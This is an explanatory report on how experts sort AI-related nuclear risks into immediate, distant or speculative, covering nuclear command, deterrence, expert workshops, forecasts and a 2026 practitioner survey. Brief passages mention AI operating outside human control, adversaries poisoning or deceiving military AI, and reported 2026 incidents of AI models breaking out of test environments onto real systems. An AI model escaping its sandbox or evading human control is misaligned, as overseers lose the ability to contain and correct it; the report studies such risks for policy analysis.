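# How experts disagree over which AI-related nuclear risks are immediate, distant or speculative

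## Nuclear command, artificial intelligence and the three labels

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the chance of nuclear war in several ways, and specialists disagree about which are already possible. Armed forces have for decades relied on simple automation to detect missile launches. Newer software reads satellite images, drafts plans and answers questions in ordinary language, and some researchers expect AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Writers loosely call the risks immediate, distant or speculative. Much of their disagreement is about machines and politics, but some of it arises because they use the same words to mean different things.

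Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine have shown interest in advanced AI for their armed forces, according to Vladislav Chernavskikh's 2024 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Their plans for AI in their nuclear forces are mostly secret.

### Deterrence and the fear of losing it

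Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker too much harm. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces had existed chiefly to win wars but would now exist to avert them. Ankit Panda cites this passage in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) and adds that nuclear-armed states have continued to ask their militaries to do much more than avert war.

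The threat of nuclear retaliation only works if some weapons would survive the enemy's first strike. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a *second-strike capability*. It depends mainly on weapons that are hard to find, such as missile submarines and mobile launchers. *Counterforce* attacks threaten this capability because they aim to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be fired. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists missile silos, bomber and submarine bases, and command centres among the typical targets.

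The same handbook chapter has a formula that shows how much depends on survival. The probability that a weapon arrives at its target is

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

where WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PLS the probability that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP the probability that it gets through enemy defences. Take a state with 100 single-warhead missiles, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that reliability and penetration are both 0.9. If 80% of the missiles survive a first strike, about 65 arrive. If the enemy learns to find them and only 10% survive, about 8 do. Eight nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, so deterrence might hold. But a government that expects to drop from 65 to 8 has a reason to fire early, and its opponent knows this.

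*Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. Some authors use the term more broadly. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) include both "crisis stability", the absence of a reason to strike first, and "arms race stability", the absence of a reason to build more weapons.

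States that fear losing their weapons on the ground can adopt *launch on warning*, a policy of being ready to fire after detecting an attack but before it lands. US officials tend to say "launch under attack", because several independent sensors would have to register the incoming missiles. Su and colleagues find that name misleading, since the American missiles would still leave before the first enemy warhead exploded. Under this policy, a leader who could otherwise deliberate for days or weeks may have only minutes, as the retired US lieutenant general Jack Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Such short deadlines are one reason strategists worry about *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows into nuclear war although neither side intended it.

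### What nuclear command consists of

*Nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, is the people, procedures and equipment that detect attacks, support decisions and carry orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of a nuclear weapon, and NC3 has to ensure that the weapons always work on a proper order and never without one. Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), count more than 250 programs, sensors and pieces of equipment in the US system. The definition varies by country. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers primarily to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, so a statement about "AI in NC3" may mean different things in the two countries.

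American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. The possible uses of AI below come largely from Austin Long's paper in the Federation's 2026 report. Long is a former deputy director for strategic stability at the US Joint Staff.

| Function | What people do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Watch for attacks, follow other states' forces and world events | Combine radar, infrared and intelligence data to judge sooner whether an attack is under way |
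| Planning | Prepare and revise options for using nuclear weapons | Sort satellite images for targets, plan bomber routes, draft new options during a crisis |
| Decision-making | Assess the situation, consult, decide | Fetch information for leaders or recommend courses of action |
| Force management | Train crews, maintain weapons, keep forces supplied and ready | Predict which parts will fail and organise logistics |
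| Force direction | Send and carry out orders to use weapons or to stop | Find a working path for an order through damaged networks, or reassign a target when a missile fails |

A single function can include very different jobs. American attack warning, which is part of situation monitoring, has four steps. Sensors on the ground and in space detect and report an event. Analysts and computers combine the reports with intelligence. Staff then check the automated displays by calling the sensor sites. Finally, a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The Defense Department looks for two sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites, before it puts the highest confidence in a warning. Software could combine more of the information and leave the commander to judge the likelihood of an attack, or it could produce its own estimate of that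 likelihood.

The same goes for *decision support*, software that sorts information or suggests options for a human who makes the decision. Long starts from the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or "Black Book", a paper binder of reference material for a president who has to decide fast. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then let the software guess what the president is looking for, and then let it recommend actions with their pros and cons. Long considers each step potentially reasonable and probably riskier than the last, and it is hard to say at which step the reference material becomes advice.

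Governments usually answer this worry by promising a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must act before a system can carry out a given step. The phrase has historically covered more than the launch order. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* includes checking information from warning systems and dealing with technical faults. Su and colleagues note that states now promising human control have yet to specify which actions it covers. A person in the loop may also add little protection because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

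### Which AI?

The oldest kind is *rule-based* automation, in which software follows if-then rules written by programmers. The Soviet Union and the United States built such systems into nuclear command during the Cold War, starting in the 1960s. Chernavskikh's examples include programs that identify a missile launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators, programs that transmit launch orders, and programs that help with targeting and guidance. These systems are fast and predictable, but programmers have to rewrite the rules when conditions change.

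*Machine learning* replaces the handwritten rules with patterns from data. During training, an algorithm goes through many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs come close to the expected ones. The finished model then applies those parameters to new data. Deep learning does this with many-layered neural networks and is good at tasks such as spotting a launcher in a satellite photograph, but people often cannot trace why the model gave a particular answer. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Marion Messmer (2025) adds that there is little crisis data to learn from because there have been few nuclear crises.

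*Large language models*, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, use machine learning on a much larger scale. They are trained on huge amounts of text and generate new text in reply to a request. They can summarise intelligence or propose a plan, but they can also state falsehoods fluently. Developers increasingly build them into *agents*, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one.

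*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that humans can. *Superintelligence* is hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task. Neither term refers to a particular design, and researchers disagree about when, or whether, such systems will arrive.

"AI in nuclear weapons" can refer to any of these, and the confusion is common in print. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported, from a workshop of thirty specialists, that AI was already in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signals processing. These statements probably conflict less than they seem to, because they use "AI" differently. The Federation's summary includes "classic", rule-based programs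 and gives the merging of early-warning data as its example, while Shanahan is writing about newer and less predictable systems. The Federation's report is also inconsistent in its use of the term. The paper by Wolfsthal and Stephenson in the same volume says that AI in the NC3 context generally means machine learning, as opposed to rule-based software.

AI's place in nuclear command varies as much as the kind of AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, but that work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. "AI in nuclear command" includes a program that guards a network against hackers, and would also include one that advises a president to fire. AI in outside systems can also be linked to nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026)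 describes a US strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the armed services, with AI central to its data analysis. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into this network.

### Immediate, distant, speculative

An *immediate* risk could come from systems that are already fielded or soon will be. A *distant* risk is plausible but needs years of further technical, military or political change. A *speculative* risk depends on a capability or decision that some people think is impossible, and critics often call it science fiction.

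The labels "immediate", "distant" and "speculative" are in common use, but they are not an agreed taxonomy. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, sorted the experts into camps instead, and other groups have sorted the risks by their own criteria. Even in AI ethics more broadly, "near-term" and "long-term" have been standard labels for years without having a single meaning. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used them for four different things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

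The four distinctions divide nuclear risks in different ways. Extremity hardly separates them, since a false alarm in an ordinary computer could lead to the same exchange of missiles as a plot by a superintelligence. Timing is also separate from certainty. A better submarine detector may be years away but rest on well-understood physics, so the risk is distant but not speculative. Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of how these distinctions get confused. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon.

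"Immediate" can mean either possible now or deployed now. Shanahan calls large language models outside nuclear command "a more immediate and underestimated risk". US agencies are trying them out, and the models' output could reach assessments that leaders later use in a nuclear crisis, even if no model is installed in nuclear command itself. A reader who takes "immediate" to mean deployed inside nuclear command will think Shanahan is wrong and look instead at the rule-based software already used in early warning. However, the Federation's 2025 workshop put that software among the low-stakes uses, and its participants were more worried about generative AI, which they could not confirm was in NC3 at all.

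Experts also disagree over what counts as "speculative". According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, automated nuclear launch "is not science fiction", because Moscow deployed a partly automatic system during the Cold War. That precedent shows that a government may want such a system and can build a version of it with simple technology. It is much weaker evidence that any government would hand the launch decision to a modern learning system. The labels also become outdated. Wolfsthal, writing for the 2025 workshop, called AI agents "rudimentary", which is no longer accurate, and warned in the same passage that risks that seem distant "may be closer than they appear".

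### Who is arguing

Nuclear strategists tend to know best how governments threaten and misread one another, and they often start from the weapons and the fears around them. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), expects that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. On this view, a government's insecurity matters more than how capable the AI is.

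Military practitioners know the procedures and the state of the equipment, though secrecy limits what they can publish. At the 2025 workshop, people with government experience doubted that AI would spread quickly through NC3, partly because much of the existing equipment is badly out of date. Machine-learning researchers know how models behave and fail, but usually know little about command arrangements.

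AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, so they look further ahead than most officers do. Nuclear war has not always been prominent in their work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls nuclear instability "an underrepresented catastrophic AI risk". Arms-control advocates know treaties, verification and what governments have been willing to sign. The groups do meet, as at a July 2026 panel described in Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, which included the head of the Arms Control Association, a Carnegie Endowment scholar, an OpenAI employee and a Nobel laureate in physics.

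They have met but still lack a common language. Participants in the Federation's 2026 roundtable complained that policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, while developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave in them. Attitudes also differ. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin used a chatbot to search for work published since 2022, excluded articles by the US military or about its opinions, and found mostly negative views of AI in nuclear weapon systems. This is a rough measure of opinion, but the need to exclude the military suggests that its views are different.

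Wolfsthal thinks many of these positions are older than the technology. People who trust nuclear deterrence tend to welcome the use of AI to support it, while people who doubt that humans can control the weapons also doubt the software. Wolfsthal has also noticed that people disagree less when they discuss a specific application. An analyst who opposes automation in nuclear operations on principle may not object to a program that predicts when a component will wear out.

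## How groups of experts have sorted the risks

Since 2017, several organisations have brought nuclear and AI specialists together, or surveyed them, to ask which risks deserve attention. The results differ partly because the organisers chose different people and asked different questions.

### Three camps at RAND

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 to explore how AI might strengthen or weaken nuclear stability by 2040. Each had a different group of participants, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018).

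The Santa Monica workshop had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The organisers assumed that world politics is easier to predict than AI, so they started from four political futures. In one, Russia gains a nuclear advantage after the collapse of New START, a treaty, now expired, that capped American and Russian long-range weapons. In the others, China catches up with the United States and Russia, Pakistan stops an Indian invasion with small nuclear weapons, or a collapsing North Korea attacks its neighbours. Participants worked out what weapons and sensors each country would have and which uses of AI it might find tempting.

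The San Francisco workshop had 19 participants. Seven said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They discussed whether AI could find hidden nuclear forces, whether it should advise leaders in a crisis, and whether nuclear arms control offers lessons for military AI. The last workshop, near Washington, had 15 participants, including people from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. The group discussed how it would handle the problems the earlier groups had raised.

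Participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability, but they disagreed on how. The nuclear specialists disagreed among themselves, as did the AI researchers. Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three camps.

*Complacents* think it is too hard to build an AI that could upset the nuclear balance. They expect missing data and decoys to defeat any such attempt even in 2040. They also think judging when to escalate is such a broad problem that a machine that outperformed people at it would outperform them at everything.

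*Alarmists* expect AI to make existing nuclear forces vulnerable or to upset the strategic balance in some other way. Some of them would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision, and a few had seen earlier attempts to write such algorithms go badly. Alarmists also argue that AI could be dangerous even if it does not work, because a government that mistakenly believes an opponent can find its missiles may build more of them or fire first.

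*Subversionists* focus on how an enemy could fool an AI by hacking it, corrupting the data it learns from or feeding it misleading inputs. This could lower or raise the risk of war. A government might relax if it is sure it can hide its missiles from an AI tracker, but it might attack if it is sure it can deceive an AI warning system.

The camps help explain why people label the same risk differently. Complacents consider the danger distant because they think the AI has to work first. Alarmists consider it much closer because they think fear of the AI is enough to create the danger. Subversionists care less about timing than about which side thinks it can fool the other.

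Geist and Lohn also considered how far AI might advance. It could stall, improve steadily, jump ahead suddenly while remaining worse than people at some things (a "limited breakout"), or become superintelligent. Their table, slightly reworded here, combines steady improvement and limited breakout because a nuclear planner would face much the same situation in both.

| Camp | AI winter | Limited breakout or steady progress | Superintelligence |
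|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Likely | Too little data, and problems too complex even for advanced AI | Unlikely to exist, but probably safer than humans |
| Alarmists | Unlikely | Algorithms that barely work would alarm opponents and could fail in use | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity |
| Subversionists | Neutral | Enemies could make AI fail catastrophically, or feel safer because they can | Resistant to both subversion and human control |

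The "AI winter" column shows how likely each camp thinks a stall is, while the middle column shows what each camp thinks would happen in that future. The table therefore doesn't show how likely each camp thinks the middle future is, although Geist and Lohn concentrate on that future. The Complacents' expectation of a winter now looks less plausible, since AI has advanced very quickly since 2017. Their point about missing data is more convincing, because even a very capable AI cannot locate a launcher that no sensor has detected.

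The workshops are weak evidence of how common each view is. Geist and Lohn do not count the members of each camp, and they warn that Complacents may have been under-represented because the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields. They also noticed that younger participants seemed more comfortable with a computer influencing nuclear decisions, but they did not measure this.

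Participants agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something possible, when people do not yet know its limits. If so, an immediate risk can shrink as the technology improves, and a distant one may be at its worst when it first arrives.

### Near-term, exaggerated or out of scope

In September 2018, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, held a two-day workshop with the group Technology for Global Security. The organisers wanted to know whether the United States should change its approach to nuclear deterrence because of AI, which risks needed attention soon, and which might be exaggerated. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) summarises what the policymakers, scholars, engineers and company representatives said, but does not state how many took part.

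Some participants thought an AI arms race had already begun. Others thought people had exaggerated AI's effects on international security, because the technology was not ready. It made odd mistakes, depended on unreliable data and worked only within narrow limits, and engineers often could not tell how it had reached an answer. These sceptics doubted that AI would soon do what its advocates hoped, but they did not think it was safe, and they warned that using it in lethal systems too early could have unpredictable results.

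Gasser and colleagues separate a problem that already exists from one that may come later. Countries already compete harder because they worry that their rivals are gaining an advantage from AI. This worry can start the competition long before any country has a real advantage. Later, one country may gain such an advantage and use it in a crisis, leaving its opponent to escalate or lose.

The workshop participants also judge it "highly unlikely" that leaders would knowingly let AI decide on a nuclear launch, because leaders of all kinds want to keep that power. They consider whether machines will always do what people want "beyond the scope of the workshop" and mention the question only in connection with films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *WarGames*. Readers could easily mistake this omission for a judgment about the risk of machines disobeying people.

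### From "inevitable" to a list of functions

By 2025, many nuclear specialists thought AI would be combined with nuclear weapons whether they liked it or not. That July, dozens of them met Nobel laureates at the University of Chicago on the eightieth anniversary of the first nuclear test. A reporter covering the meeting for Wired asked roughly a dozen of the specialists about AI. In Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the reporter recalls being told that the combination was inevitable and had probably already begun.

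Many of them were less sure what this would mean. Mallory Stewart, a former US assistant secretary of state for arms control, wanted governments to keep reassessing the risks as AI changed, but thought that cutting it off entirely would be a problem too. The laureates' declaration called for human control over nuclear command, more time for decisions, and at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force. The interviews show what some well-informed people thought, but the reporter asked only people who had come to a meeting about the dangers of nuclear war. Also, calling the change "inevitable" does not identify which uses of AI are dangerous.

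The Federation of American Scientists took up that question at a roundtable in Washington on 10 February 2026. More than 60 people attended, from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. They looked at what the AI would do rather than dividing opinion into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI", which they thought unhelpful. Their categories were the five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine, plus weapons research, communications, and diagnostics and maintenance.

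Participants thought AI in research and development might be among the less risky uses and that AI in decision support could be extremely risky. But many functions include both safer and more dangerous uses. "Force direction" could mean a fully automated launch or just a more reliable communications link. AI that combines data from warning sensors might cause a false alarm, while AI that helps analyse intelligence might prevent a misunderstanding. One panelist worried about speed in any function, because slow human channels give diplomats time to calm a crisis.

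The roundtable reached no overall verdict on whether AI makes nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. Its report recommends specifying the function, the AI system and the person's role before judging the risk. This makes it easier to see what two people disagree about, but it works best for a country's use of AI in its own nuclear forces. It does not clearly cover an opponent's AI that can find those forces, a danger the Federation's report raises separately. The report gives no votes or scores, so it does not show how many participants shared each judgement.

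### Probabilities from forecasters

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters" for numerical estimates in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study published by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. The superforecasters had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting contests. The specialists needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The researchers also asked people to nominate colleagues who agreed with them and colleagues who did not. Participants spent a median of nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024.

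The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Members of the public answered the same question in a shorter survey.

| Group | Number | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

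The specialists disagreed widely, with a quarter answering 1% or less and another quarter 18.5% or more. Williams and colleagues also asked about four contentious beliefs: whether deterrence is fragile, whether a nuclear strike would bring nuclear retaliation, whether nuclear energy helps weapons spread, and whether complete disarmament is desirable. The specialists and superforecasters did not differ significantly on any of them, so these beliefs probably do not explain why the specialists' median was five times higher.

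The study divides nuclear explosions, other than tests, into three kinds. In a *deliberate* explosion, a government attacks with accurate information about the situation. In an *inadvertent* one, a government fires because it wrongly believes it is under attack. In an *accidental* one, a weapon explodes without an order from leaders because safeguards have failed. An AI false alarm could cause an inadvertent explosion. The median specialist put the chance of an inadvertent explosion before 2030 at 1.3%, compared with 0.1% for the median superforecaster, and both would triple their estimate of a catastrophe if such an explosion happened. These estimates cover every cause, so they do not measure how much of the danger comes from AI.

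Wars had a large effect on the forecasts. The median specialist saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and an invasion would more than double the estimated risk of catastrophe. By contrast, the median participant would not change the forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This is surprising, because many participants at RAND and Livermore feared that finding hidden forces would undermine deterrence. But a submarine can become easier to detect and still be very hard to destroy.

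In a question about policy, the researchers asked participants to suppose that the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom had agreed on how to assess the risks of AI in NC3 and had stopped using high-risk models there. The median specialist thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. Among the specialists, 78% thought it would reduce the risk, and the other 22% thought it would make no difference. For comparison, the median specialist expected a 25% cut from a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states.

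A 20% cut is large, but it does not mean that AI causes a fifth of the risk, because the agreement might help partly by making the five governments cooperate, and it would leave out the other four nuclear-armed states. The median reduction was also small in absolute terms, at half a percentage point among specialists and 0.04 percentage points among superforecasters.

The forecasts also look far ahead. Williams and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for this kind of forecasting comes from questions about the next one to six months. Old forecasts are hard to check. In 2005, US senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack in the next ten years, and their median answer was 20%. No attack happened, but this does not prove them wrong, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

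### The 2026 survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked about AI much more directly. It invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Most listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and only 15% listed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

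The respondents' median guess was that AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain would appear in 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median guess for AI that significantly surpasses humans was 2038, though 20 respondents said this would never happen. Two experts who agree about how a risk would work may still disagree about whether it is close or distant if one expects human-level AI in 2032 and the other in 2060.

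Respondents also gave a median probability of 33% that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. Yet only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Respondents may think that people would survive most losses of control, or they may have counted fairly minor failures as AI "outside human control".

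Most respondents (54%) said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to reduce the risk. Another 27% were uncertain, and 12% chose "Other", generally because the effect would depend on things such as how the two countries use AI and which is ahead. Respondents agreed less on how AI would change conflict in general. The largest group, 32%, was unsure, while 23% expected new conflict between great powers and 19% expected more frequent regional wars.

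The respondents agreed most about red lines, meaning uses of AI that they would forbid:

- 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 89% said that AI should not control NC3 autonomously.
- 70% said that AI should not start military actions on its own if these could lead to escalation between states.

A self-selected group of 42, mostly specialists in defence or weapons of mass destruction, answered a separate set of nuclear questions. Half were concerned about putting current or near-term AI into NC3, 21% were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. Among their top three nuclear risks, 62% named errors or ambiguity in the AI's output, 62% named automation bias under time pressure, and 52% named the difficulty of seeing how the AI works. In their written answers, they worried more about nuclear use by mistake than about a deliberate attack. Several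 would trust predictable, traceable software more than generative AI. Some feared that a weaker state would build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctions.

### What the exercises can and cannot show

| Exercise | Participants | How AI came in | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2017 (Geist and Lohn) | 16, 19 and 15 | Effects on nuclear stability by 2040 | Three camps |
| Livermore, 2018 (Gasser and colleagues) | Number not given | Which risks are near and which exaggerated | Summary of discussion |
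| Forecasting study, 2024 (Williams and colleagues) | 110 specialists, 41 superforecasters | A policy on AI in nuclear command | Probabilities |
| Chicago, 2025 (Angry Planet) | About a dozen interviewed | A reporter's questions | Impressions |
| Washington, 2026 (Federation of American Scientists) | More than 60 | Uses of AI in nuclear forces | Risks by function |
| Practitioner survey, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 111, of whom 42 on nuclear questions | Military AI, timelines and loss of control | Percentages and medians |

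When participants discussed AI in nuclear command, they mostly worried that people would rely on AI that was wrong or misjudge what an opponent's AI could do. The RAND participants dismissed the Hollywood story of a malevolent machine firing the missiles. At Livermore in 2018, the organisers treated loss of control as out of scope, but by 2026 the organisers of the practitioner survey were asking for its probability. AI had become much more capable in between, but the organisers were also different people, which may partly explain the change.

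Funding may have influenced the choice of questions, even if it did not influence the answers. The Future of Life Institute supported both the Washington roundtable and the practitioner survey. In 2025, it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The survey's publisher says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise.

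None of these exercises used a random sample of experts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that their survey probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Yet in the foreword, Shanahan and the Institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from being too biased in either direction. A larger sample reduces chance variation, but it does not correct this bias if the organisers mainly reach people who worry about AI. All the survey's respondents were also based in the United States. The forecasting study included more countries, with as many specialists from South Asia as from the United States, but very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. These exercises therefore provide little evidence of how Chinese, Russian or North Korean specialists would sort the risks.

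Some people also took part in more than one project. Bridget Williams is an author of both the forecasting study and the practitioner survey. Jon Wolfsthal was among the experts interviewed to help shape the forecasting study, and he later led the project behind the Washington roundtable. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it means that similar findings do not independently confirm one another.

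Organisers kept most participants anonymous. Anonymity lets officials speak more freely, and many probably would not take part without it. But readers cannot check who held which view, how much each person knew about real nuclear systems, or whether the same people attended several meetings.

The percentages are harder to interpret than they look because the wording of a leading nuclear risk varies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it in one place as an erroneous AI-assisted "strategic warning" and in another as erroneous "recommendations". A false report of incoming missiles is a different failure from bad advice about how to respond, and since their report does not include the questionnaire, readers cannot tell which one the respondents had in mind.

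Summaries can also change the meaning of survey results. The survey found a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control, but the online summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), reports that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. The foreword says that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept, but that majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

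The nuclear group had only 42 people, so even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 62% figures would be about 15 percentage points. The answers may also be out of date, because the survey closed on 15 July 2026. Later that month and in August, companies and a government institute disclosed several incidents in which AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted on real systems.

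These percentages also count opinions rather than measure risk. The 54% figure is the share of respondents who thought AI raised the risk of escalation between the United States and China, not the probability of escalation or the size of the increase. If every respondent thought AI raised the risk very slightly, the result would be 100%. If a third thought AI would double the risk and the rest expected no effect, the result would be only 33%, although the average expected increase might be much larger. Rankings don't measure the size of a risk either, because someone who considers all the listed dangers remote can still pick a top three. The 96% who want humans to make every nuclear decision were saying what governments should do, not predicting what they will do.

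## The criteria that decide where a risk is placed

Experts seldom state what test they are using when they call a nuclear risk immediate, distant or speculative. Their arguments usually come down to one or more of seven questions:

1. Does the technology work?
2. Has anyone fielded it, or paid for it?
3. Would a government choose to use it?
4. Could belief in it do harm, whether or not it works?
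5. Has something similar happened before?
6. How many further things would have to happen?
7. How much warning would there be?

A risk can seem immediate by one criterion and distant by another, so two people can agree on the facts about a system and still classify the risk differently.

### Whether it works, and who has it

Evidence that AI is unreliable makes some nuclear risks look more distant and others look closer. AI that searches for hidden missiles is most dangerous if it works, so evidence that it is unreliable makes that risk look more distant. The same kind of evidence makes a false alarm look closer, because AI that watches for incoming missiles is most dangerous when it fails.

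The best evidence would come from realistic tests, in which trained operators use the system while an opposing team tries to fool it. Nuclear uses are hard to test this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz points out that developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm on simulated attacks. A high score would show only that the algorithm recognises the attacks its designers imagined. Results on one task are also a poor guide to results on another. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

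Predictions about when something will work are even weaker evidence. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher thought algorithms would be able to do mathematical research themselves in about 45 years. The answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85, but AI systems were proving new theorems within ten years of the survey.

It should be easier to find out whether anyone has funded or fielded a system, since budgets, contracts and exercises leave traces, but secrecy hides many of them. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter to ensure retaliation after an attack on its leadership, and specialists still disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

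Where a risk is placed also depends on where nuclear command is taken to end. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on hype and reality says AI has long been part of the capabilities that feed nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), such as tracking and pattern recognition. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing American early warning as semi-automated and treats AI integration as a question for the current modernisation. Here too, the two descriptions probably use "AI" differently. Nuclear budgets are also misleading evidence of AI use, because they would not show an analyst using an ordinary chatbot in a crisis.

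### What governments would choose, and what they fear

Even if engineers can build a dangerous system, a government may not want it. Horowitz argues that militaries want their weapons to work and that leaders want to keep control of escalation, so it is odd to assume they would fully automate early warning. Doctrine and purchasing decisions are the best evidence of what governments want. In 2016, the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said the plan was for the new B-21 to have a crew, and cited its nuclear role as a reason to keep people on board. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin described a Russian project for an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, which Horowitz admits is "a large caveat" to his argument.

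Official promises are easier to find but harder to interpret. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that such assurances settle the matter for every nuclear power. A promise that humans will make the decision still allows software to shape it, and a promise made in peacetime is poor evidence of what a government would do after losing half its satellites.

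Some dangers do not depend on a working AI system, as the Alarmists at RAND's workshops pointed out. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controls a weapon. But if fear of an opponent's AI were enough to make a risk immediate, every rumoured weapon would qualify. An analyst would therefore look for changes in how the worried government moves its forces, what it buys and how quickly it could launch. Speeches count for less, because officials can use a foreign threat to justify weapons they already wanted.

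### Precedents, steps and warning

In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely showed an incoming American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. People often cite this case as a precedent for AI false alarms, although Oko did not use machine learning. The case is good evidence that a computer can raise a false alarm and that a person can stop it, but much weaker evidence about how often an AI would raise one, or whether an officer who had relied on a good AI for years would doubt it.

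A lack of precedents can also mislead. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, considers estimating the risk of nuclear war from one nuclear conflict in 80 years. An estimate based only on that record would not change even if Putin announced a nuclear war on live television.

Sceptics often count the steps between today's technology and a catastrophe. To destroy a country's mobile missile launchers, Horowitz notes, an attacker would have to track all of them at once, send their positions to the attacking forces and hit them before they moved. The probability that *n* steps all occur is

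P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of that step if the earlier ones have already happened. If five steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%.

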